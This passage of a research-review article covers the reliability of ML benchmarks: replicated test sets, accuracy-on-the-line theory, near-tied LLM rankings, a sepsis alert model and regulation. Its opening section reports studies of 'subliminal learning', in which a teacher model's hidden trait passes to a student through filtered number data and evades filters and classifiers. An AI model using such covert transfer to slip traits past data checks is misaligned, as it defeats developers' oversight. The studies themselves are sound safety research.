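| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

When both the weights and the order differed, chance alone would rarely have made more than about 2% of runs succeed, so the 19% is a real effect, though a weak one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. With number lists, transfer still worked best by far when the teacher and student shared a base model. When the student instead learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities, pairs from the same model had no consistent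 advantage.

Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their tests, subliminal learning was strongest when the added set was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get subliminal learning when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the title of Nief, Fu and colleagues' paper is too strong.

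Nief and colleagues also found that a trait may depend on whether the conversation begins with the same standard instruction as in training. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that instruction but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A developer who tested the student without the instruction could easily miss the trait. The seed used to generate the numbers also mattered much more than the seed used for training, so two datasets from the same teacher can affect a student very differently.

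The filters miss the trait because they check for forbidden words and wrong formats, but the datasets do differ. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than guessing (AUC 0.53). A more elaborate method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* could approximately reconstruct the teacher's hidden instruction from the filtered numbers, even when training on them had hardly changed the student.

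## Why scores move while model rankings often hold

When researchers rebuild a dataset, a model that was 83% accurate on the original often gets a different score, but it usually still outperforms the models it outperformed before. The replications described so far mostly fit this pattern.

| What changed | Scores | Order of the models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test rebuilt | 3 to 15 points lower | No model of 34 moved more than four places |
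| ImageNet test rebuilt | About 12 points lower on average | No model of 67 moved more than five places |
| MNIST's lost digits recovered | Up to 0.4 points lower | Hardly changed |
| SQuAD rebuilt from new Wikipedia articles | 1.5 points lower on average | The best model stayed first |
| Leaked questions marked wrong, four language models | 1 to 17 points lower | The first model became the last |

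Model rankings changed when one model had an advantage the others lacked, as ERNIE did with leaked questions. They also changed when scores were close and the tests were small, as with the vision-language models ranked on random sets of 100 questions.

### One difficulty per image, one skill per model

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how accuracy can drop sharply while the order stays the same. Every image has a difficulty $\tau$ and every model has a skill $s$, each a single number. The chance that the model gets the image right is

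$$\Phi(s - \tau),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below $z$. If skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If skill is higher by 1, it is 84%.

Suppose that the difficulties in a test set also follow a bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The model's accuracy on the whole set is its average chance over all the images. To find it, let $Z$ be a random draw from the standard bell curve. Then $\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the probability that $Z$ is below $s-\tau$, or in other words that $Z+\tau$ is below $s$. The sum of two independent bell-curve quantities follows a bell curve too, here with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$. The accuracy is therefore

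$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

The probit transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$, reverses $\Phi$. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Applying it to the accuracy on an old test set (1) and a new one (2) gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1) = \frac{s-\mu_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) = \frac{s-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

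Solving the first equation for $s$ and substituting it into the second removes the skill and leaves a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) = \underbrace{\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}}_{\text{slope}}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1) + \underbrace{\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}}_{\text{shift}}$$

The slope and shift depend only on the two test sets, so every model falls on the same line.

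Suppose two models have skills of 1.25 and 0.625, and two test sets both have $\sigma = 0.75$, which makes the square root 1.25. The mean difficulty is 0 in the first test set and 0.25 in the second.

| Model | Old test, probit | Old accuracy | New test, probit | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 1.25 / 1.25 = 1.0 | 84% | 1.00 / 1.25 = 0.8 | 79% |
| Weaker | 0.625 / 1.25 = 0.5 | 69% | 0.375 / 1.25 = 0.3 | 62% |

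Both models lose 0.2 on the probit scale, but the stronger one loses 5 percentage points and the weaker one 7. The same rise in difficulty lowers a score by fewer points near 100%, because the bell curve is low there.

The published accuracies fit this pattern well. On the probit scale, PNASNet-large lost 0.36 on the rebuilt ImageNet test, ResNet-152 lost 0.34 and AlexNet lost 0.31. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 percentage points and the weakest lost 15.4, but their probit losses were 0.45 and 0.50, a difference within the margin of error. The slopes above 1 that Recht and colleagues found in percentage points may therefore mostly reflect the 100% limit on accuracy rather than greater robustness in better models.

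Recht and colleagues offer their model as an illustration that might inform later experiments, and caution against taking it as the true explanation. They note that other rising curves would also produce a line. The model can't produce a change of rank, because it assumes that more skill always means more accuracy on any test set. In that sense it assumes the stable order instead of explaining it. Its practical usefulness depends on whether one number per image and one per classifier are enough.

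One skill level per model and one difficulty level per image are enough to describe the results on many images. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven deliberately different models on the ImageNet validation images. Nearly all the models got the same 46.0% of the images right and the same 11.5% wrong. People shown one image of each kind could tell which was harder for networks 81% of the time. But when the researchers removed both groups of images, many pairs of models shared hardly more errors than chance would produce. So on images of middling difficulty, models have different strengths that a single skill level can't describe.

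### The line on other datasets

Taori and colleagues checked whether the line appears only on rebuilt tests. They fitted it to 78 ImageNet models with no special training for robustness, using a transformation much like the probit. The share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for, $r^2$, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, which is far harder for these models. For frames from two collections of videos, it was 0.95 and 0.83. The 0.83 may be due to categories that match ImageNet's poorly.

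Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and extended the comparison to other tasks.

| Training data | New test data | $R^2$ on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same ten classes, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
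| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with random noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, even old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer, changing the settings or using as little as 1% of the training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

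Miller, Taori and colleagues also give a theory that, unlike the difficulty model, suggests when the line should break. Imagine two classes of examples as two clouds of points in a space with $d$ dimensions, centred on $m$ and $-m$, with noise of size $r$ in every direction. A linear classifier separates them by looking along one direction, $w$. In the new data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor $a$ and the noise by a factor $g$, and the centres also move by an amount $b$ in a random direction $\delta$. Working out the accuracy before and after gives

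$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + \frac{b}{g\,r}\cos(w,\delta).$$

The first term is a straight line that all classifiers share. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's direction and the random movement. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the cosine would be about 0.02 and the second term is close to zero.

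The cosine doesn't vanish if the data move along a direction that the models use. If some classifiers rely on the colour of a stain and the stain changes, the cosine is large for those classifiers and small for the rest, so they no longer all fall on one line. The theory also requires the noise to keep its shape. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this by replacing the ordinary random noise in the last row of the table with noise that varied in the same way as CIFAR-10 images, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The theory treats the data as two round clouds, which real images are not, but its prediction held in a test it could have failed.

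### Retraining on a deliberately different dataset

All these experiments test finished models on new data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked instead whether the network designs that won on ImageNet would have won on another dataset. They built a dataset with the same number of classes, 1,000, and 1,000 images in each, but tried to make everything else different. The classes do not overlap with ImageNet's and are mostly unrelated to one another, whereas ImageNet has many dog breeds. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images. Salaudeen and Hardt used a language model that had never been trained on images to select those whose captions best matched each class's definition. No person checked the resulting labels, so many are wrong.

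Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine designs from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to networks from the 2020s, and gave each the same budget for tuning the same few settings. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from roughly 40% to 60% on ImageNot. The nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and each one's relative improvement over AlexNet was similar across the two.

Nine designs would match a given order by chance about once in 363,000 tries, so the agreement is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that were notable advances, and these are more likely to stay in order than dozens of models with similar scores. They also mention earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, in which the order did not fully hold on some smaller and older datasets. A stable ranking may therefore depend more on a dataset's scale and variety than on clean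 labels.

### Models that lie off the line

A model that learned from other data can do better on a new test than its old score predicts. Taori and colleagues call the difference *effective robustness*. If $\beta(x)$ is the new accuracy that the line predicts for a model with old accuracy $x$, then

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}).$$

Of the 204 models tested, mainly those trained on far more data than ImageNet contains had a positive $\rho$ on new collections of images, and even they gained only about one or two points. More data didn't always help; one network trained on 300 million images had a $\rho$ of −0.23 points. PE-Core-L, a newer model, scores about 5 points above the 2019 line on ImageNetV2.

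Two models that tie on the old test can thus score several points apart on the new one if they were trained on different data. Miller, Taori and colleagues investigated why by testing networks on CIFAR-10 images after training them only on ImageNet, which has matching classes. Nothing in this training favoured the original CIFAR-10 test over a rebuilt one. The networks' scores fell on a separate line, with a smaller drop, but were still lower on the rebuilt test. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original collection, and part from new images that are harder for all these networks.

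### When the line breaks or slopes downward

Model rankings fail to hold most clearly on Camelyon, the collection of lymph node slides from Dutch hospitals. Miller, Taori and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each design over ten training runs did not restore a linear relationship between accuracy at the familiar hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Choosing the best model by its score at the familiar hospitals would therefore have been close to choosing at random.

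The way people select images can also stop models' scores on two test sets from following a straight line. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that one ResNet-50 had got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on them, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models. A test built this way therefore mostly separates models that are better than the one used to select its images.

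Models that score higher on familiar data sometimes do worse on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) took ten networks trained on Camelyon and retrained only the last layer of each, with different random seeds and for different lengths of time. For nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate at the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. The pattern was faint with ordinary training, because the versions differed little at the familiar hospitals. It became obvious when the researchers used a method that pushes the versions to rely on different features.

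When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the longest-trained versions, the downward pattern disappeared. They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns by comparing too narrow a range of models, and they found similar patterns in four of five other datasets. One of these, Waterbirds, is artificial and deliberately reverses the link between birds and backgrounds, but another involves classifying scientific abstracts from different years.

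Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to make the line slope downward, so that models with higher accuracy on the original data have lower accuracy on the new data. They worked out conditions for this in a linear model.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the upward line shows a weakness in the tests, although many researchers had taken it as a sign that shortcuts rarely do harm in practice. If a shortcut stopped working in the new data, the models that relied on it most would score higher on the old test and lower on the new one. A test with a clear upward line therefore probably contains no such change, and it can't show whether a model would cope with one. Salaudeen and colleagues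 found this fault in most of the leading datasets for testing robustness.

Sanmi Koyejo gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a chest tube, so a model can score well by detecting the tube. If a second hospital also X-rays patients after treatment, detecting the tube raises accuracy on both hospitals' tests. But the model misses patients who have not been treated yet.

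The argument is convincing for tests that are meant to reveal shortcuts. ImageNetV2 had a different purpose, and its makers could answer their question from its line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues advise researchers to prefer tests without the line, but a missing line does not prove that a test is good, because it can also result from too few examples or from noise, as with the altered CIFAR-10 images.

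### Near-ties between language models

Neighbouring models at the top of a leaderboard are often less than one point apart. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied whether the order of such closely ranked models depends on which questions are in the test. They used answers to five well-known tests from thousands of language models in five families, including Llama and Qwen.

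Some questions favour one family over another even among models of equal general ability. Zheng and Yang kept the half of each test's questions that showed this effect least, while preserving the mix of topics and difficulty. To avoid circularity, they chose the questions using models from one group of owners and ranked models from another. They also drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix, because any shorter test will reverse some close pairs by chance. The table covers pairs of models from different families that scored within one point of each other on the full test.

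| Test | Pairs reversed, selected half | Pairs reversed, typical random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order, so the overall ranking was stable. But for near-ties on MMLU-Pro, the order on the full test predicted the order on the selected half little better than chance. No family gained on every test, so the results don't point to a general bias towards one developer. A question that favours one family may measure something that family really does better, so the selected half isn't the "correct" version of the test.

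*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a test with 899 questions. The top model stayed first in 94% of random halves of the test, but differences below about two points were too small to distinguish from chance. The 94% figure somewhat overstates how stable the ranking is, because every question in a random half also counts towards the full ranking.

### Error rates and subgroups

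A ranking doesn't show how often the best model is wrong, which someone deciding whether to use a model at all needs to know. If three models score 99%, 98% and 97% on one test and 59%, 58% and 57% on another, their ranking is the same. PNASNet-large remained among the top three on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but its error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, a relative increase of about 63%. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider ImageNet scores weak evidence of error rates on other images, but they consider the rankings good enough for tracking progress in engineering.

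A better average can also hide worse results for most of the cases. Here is an invented example with 1,000 X-rays:

| Group | X-rays | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 750 | 600 (80%) | 585 (78%) |
| Smaller group | 250 | 100 (40%) | 150 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 735 (73.5%) |

Model B ranks first because of its large gain in the smaller group, although it is worse for three quarters of the patients.

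Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found something similar in real X-rays. They trained 1,800 models to recognise whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. Models that were more accurate on familiar images also tended to be more accurate on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search the new images for a subset with the lowest possible correlation. It found a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Compared with the full set, this subset had a somewhat higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs and a different mix of sex and race.

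An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked the subset on models that had played no part in the search. The correlation stayed negative, even when these models had quite different designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none. The effect was much smaller elsewhere, and in a collection of drawings and photographs the largest such subset was only 6% of the images. In the published version, they softened their conclusion from saying that the upward line is "often" a product of averaging to saying that it "can be".

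The correlation of −0.60 gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The models that looked better may have missed many more abnormalities in those 55,000 images or only slightly more. To find out, a hospital would have to count the errors in each group of patients, but the search doesn't produce groups a doctor could name in advance.

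## What a test result can support in a reliability claim

Suppose a company offers a hospital a system that is "96% accurate". The hospital can't work out from that figure alone how many mistakes to expect. It also needs to know how many cases the test contained, where they came from, what counted as a right answer and how well a trivial rule would have done. If 4% of patients have a disease, for example, a program that calls everyone healthy is also 96% accurate.

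### What more test cases can reduce

Sampling error is the easiest source of uncertainty to handle. A score of 96% on 1,000 independent test cases has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, which falls to about 0.4 points with 10,000 cases.

The usual formula fails when a system makes no mistakes at all, because it then gives a margin of zero. Statisticians instead ask how high the true failure rate $p$ could be without making such a clean result very unlikely. The chance of $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

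$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%, or one in 3,300 cases. A service that handles a million cases a day could still fail on about 300 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million test cases without a failure.

The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the test cases. If all 10,000 scans came from one make of scanner, the system could fail every time on another make. The bound also no longer holds if the developers fixed failures they found and reran the same cases.

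| Why a score may mislead | Do more cases from the same source help? | What does help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in which cases were drawn | Yes | More cases |
| Developers tuned the system on the test | Only if the cases are new | An untouched test set |
| Choices in selecting and labelling cases | No | Several tests built independently |
| Retraining with another random seed | No | Testing the exact version in use |
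| Differences between sites | No | More sites |
| A different mix of easy and hard cases | No | A separate error rate for each kind |
| Changes after release | No | Monitoring |

For differences between sites, the number of hospitals in a test can matter much more than the number of patients. Suppose that a system's accuracy $a$ averages 96% across hospitals but varies between them with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 2 points. If developers test $n$ cases at each of $k$ hospitals, the average they measure has a standard deviation of

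$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{a(1-a)}{kn}}.$$

To forecast the accuracy at one further hospital, they must add $\tau^2$ under the root, because that hospital will differ from the average too.

| Test | Uncertainty in the average | Uncertainty for one new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hospitals, 2,500 cases each | 1.02 points | 2.24 points |
| 4 hospitals, 25,000 cases each | 1.00 points | 2.24 points |
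| 16 hospitals, 625 cases each | 0.54 points | 2.07 points |

Testing ten times as many cases at the same four hospitals makes almost no difference. Spreading the original 10,000 cases over 16 hospitals nearly halves the uncertainty in the average but hardly improves the forecast for a new hospital. The calculation also assumes that the tested hospitals are a random sample of those that will use the system, which is rarely true of hospitals that volunteer for studies.

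The formula for tests with no failures also applies to whole hospitals. If a system performs acceptably at all three of three randomly chosen hospitals, the upper 95% bound on the share of hospitals where it doesn't is $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%. Success at all of 20 hospitals would lower the bound to 14%, and getting it below 5% takes success at all of 59. Engineers may also have grounds for confidence that don't come from the test, such as knowing that all the hospitals use the same scanner.

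### When the mix of cases changes

A system's error rate can rise at a new site even if it handles every kind of case exactly as well as before. Suppose it is wrong on 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. At a hospital where a tenth of the cases are hard, its error rate is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%.$$

At a hospital where a quarter are hard, it is

$$0.75 \times 2\% + 0.25 \times 20\% = 6.5\%.$$

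The company's claim of 96% is true at the first hospital, while the second will see about 70% more mistakes.

If the company publishes both error rates, the second hospital can count its own hard cases and work out the 6.5% before buying. This calculation doesn't work if the hospital's hard cases are harder than the ones in the test, for instance because its scanner is older. Someone also has to know which cases are hard.

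### A sepsis alarm in four health systems

Early treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which makes patient-record software, released a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 a University of Michigan team tested it on the university's own patients and measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in outside tests of this first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is good.

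The first version used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, which may have been part of the trouble. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so such a model can score well by relying on the doctor's suspicion.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting as soon as each had switched to the new version. The model gave every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers used the same definition of sepsis everywhere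 and found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of cases at each.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who were flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

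Each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.01, so the range from 0.82 to 0.92 is not due to chance. The new version did better than the old one at all four systems, so their ranking was stable even though the scores varied.

The new version is a milder case than the first. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the outside results were mostly as good or better but varied much more. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026), which covers several of the company's models, mostly in their first versions, found that outside scores were lower and highly variable.

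The cutoffs would matter most to a hospital setting up the alarm. If Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. But all four systems had retrained the model on their own patients, so they were not running quite the same model, which may explain part of the difference in cutoffs.

Sepsis was over three times as common in Oregon as at MetroHealth, so alerts there should have been far more trustworthy. Of every 1,000 visits in Oregon, 64 involved sepsis, and the cutoff flagged 38 of them. At MetroHealth's false-alarm rate of 4%, there would also have been 37 false alarms, and about half of the flagged patients would have had sepsis. But Oregon's false-alarm rate was 12%, which meant 112 false alarms, and only about a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis.

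Wong and colleagues think the type of patient explains much of the variation. Infections that patients arrive with seem easier to detect than those that develop during a long stay. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, a specialist centre with more complicated patients. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by comparing similar patients across the four systems.

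The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total. Many of the excluded patients may have been obviously ill, but a hospital that expected the alarm to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would be overestimating it.

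Accuracy, the figure in the company's claim, would be the least useful measure here. At its cutoff, the model was right about 95% of the time at MetroHealth, while a program that never raised an alarm would have been right 98% of the time.

### Which claim the evidence supports

An AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. In *Clinically credible MRI radiogenomics in adult-type diffuse gliomas* (2026), Cheng reviews models that predict gene changes in brain tumours from MRI scans and sets out what further claims would require. A claim that a model's probabilities are accurate at a clinic requires calibration, which means that about 80% of the patients given an 80% chance of having a certain mutation there should have it. A model can rank patients perfectly without being calibrated. A claim that the model helps doctors requires a comparison with what they could already tell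 from the scan, and a claim that it improves care requires measuring what happens when doctors use it.

Cheng describes these research models as more convincing on their own datasets than on others. One model for detecting mutations in the IDH gene had an AUC of 0.972 in repeated tests within its own data and 0.764 on another dataset. A second model's AUC fell from about 0.90 to 0.68. With an AUC that low, a model might still help researchers find likely candidates for a study, but it could hardly replace a tissue test.

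Sites can also differ in what they count as a right answer. For another marker, MGMT, a 2026 multicentre study treated laboratory readings of 8% or less as negative, 11% or more as positive, and readings in between as a grey area. If one hospital counts the grey area as positive and another counts it as negative, the same model will get different scores on identical patients.

### What regulators ask for

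A regulator can require a well-documented process for collecting data, or evidence that a system works where people will use it. The EU's AI Act mainly requires the process. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit decisions. Article 10, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to manage how they collect, label and clean data, to examine the data for bias, and to state their assumptions about what the data measure.

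The binding text of Article 10 also requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The Commission's summary omits these qualifiers and calls for datasets that are representative and free of errors. The data must also reflect the particular setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A provider could meet this last requirement with data from similar places, because the article does not require a test at each site.

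Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The article sets no minimum accuracy and does not require separate figures for each site, so a single "96%" might well satisfy this requirement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness.

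None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that developers have no access to the test data. It considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The FDA also recommends that companies report results by site, equipment and patient group, with confidence intervals, and explain any difference between the tested and released versions. It asks them to describe how the data were labelled, including the instructions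 to annotators and how much experts disagreed.

The draft therefore covers both process and performance, but three sites still have to represent every other hospital. As calculated above, three good results out of three are weak evidence about the rest. The FDA acknowledges that testing before release may not control all risks, since patients and equipment change. Yet it generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which is for products similar to one already on the market. It may require one for devices that take other routes.

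The guidance is not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on devices built on generative AI. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the agency's discussion paper, which sets no requirements for now, compares assessing such devices to training doctors, with benchmark tests first and confirmation in the clinic afterwards.

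Technical standards for datasets also tend to focus on process. The international series ISO/IEC 5259, published in 2024 and 2025, describes how an organisation should manage the quality of data for machine learning. One part lists properties to measure, including completeness, balance and representativeness. The organisation chooses which properties matter for its purpose and sets its own targets. It can follow the series carefully without testing a model where it will be used.

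### Better tests and what they cost

The most direct way to find out how much a recipe leaves open is to have several teams build a test from it. The three ImageNet tests that Recht and colleagues selected from one pool gave average scores up to 14 points apart. A developer who builds several tests should report the spread as well as the average. Suppose a system scores 96%, 94% and 92% on three tests. The average is 94% and the standard deviation is 2 points. With so few values, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 4.30, which gives

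$$94 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 94 \pm 5.0.$$

Five tests with the same spread would halve the margin to 2.5 points. But each additional test may cost as much as the first, and if one team builds them all, they will all reflect that team's habits.

A cheaper option is to use separate annotators. If people's votes decide which cases enter a test, other people should measure how clear or difficult those cases are. Otherwise the chance votes that admit a case also distort its measurement, as happened in the rebuilt ImageNet test. A team can also split the votes it already has, using half to select cases and half to measure them, although each half will be noisier. The second set of votes reveals the bias but doesn't remove it, so the team still has to correct the results.

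Testing at every site gives the most relevant evidence, and its cost depends heavily on how rare the condition is. To measure a detection rate of about 60% to within 5 points, a hospital needs

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.05^2} \approx 369$$

patients with sepsis. If 3.5% of visits involve sepsis, that means about 10,500 visits. Emory's six hospitals had that many in less than two weeks, but a hospital with 5,000 visits a year would need over two years. Small hospitals could pool their results, at the risk of hiding the differences between them. Sepsis is also a convenient case because a computer can derive the labels from patient records. For scans or tissue slides, experts may have to check each case.

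Ideally, a hospital would first run a new system silently and compare its warnings with what happened to patients. Wong and colleagues could not do this with both versions of the sepsis model because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

A developer can also limit the claim by stating the conditions under which it holds. In its draft, the FDA asks for a list of compatible equipment and scanning protocols. Epic's advice about the first hour is another such limit. As that example shows, a narrower claim is more dependable but covers fewer patients. A list of conditions also leaves out any that nobody thought of.

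Monitoring can catch problems that nobody listed in advance, but slowly. Suppose staff check 200 random cases a month from a system that usually gets 4% wrong, and investigate whenever they find 14 or more errors. They will raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the error rate doubles to 8%, they have about a 75% chance of noticing in the first month. With a smaller sample, they would have to accept more false alarms or longer delays.

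The system can also influence the labels used to monitor it. The definition of sepsis in the study by Wong and colleagues depends partly on whether doctors ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert may prompt those orders, and the patient then counts as a correctly predicted case. The effect was probably small in this study, because recorded sepsis did not change significantly after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. It could be larger in a hospital introducing its first alarm.

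Fixing a fault changes the system, so the original test result applies only to the old version. The National Law Review describes final FDA guidance, issued in August 2025, on plans that let companies agree with the agency in advance on certain changes to an AI device. Such a plan can speed up a repair, but someone still has to test the repaired system.

### Why standardise at all

Defenders of standardised data collection can reply that its purpose is to make results comparable and faults traceable, not to guarantee the same score everywhere. *Medical imaging in immunotherapy response evaluation* (Cui, Piao and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from cancer scans. Programs that measure the texture and shape of tumours used to calculate the same feature in different ways. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative published reference values for 169 features, so that any laboratory can check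 its software against them.

If two laboratories' programs both reproduce the reference values and their results still disagree, the laboratories can largely rule out the feature calculations as the cause. Cui and colleagues say the standard ensures that differences between institutions reflect the disease rather than the software, but those differences can also come from scanners, which alter the images before any software measures them, as the brain studies found. Cui and colleagues don't treat the standard as a substitute for outside tests, and they call data from a different institution, scanner manufacturer or region the minimum for any claim that a model generalises.

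Because the replications followed a shared procedure, Miller and colleagues could likewise trace the lower scores on Reddit to the texts and questions, and Yadav and Bottou could find the half-pixel shift in the MNIST digits.
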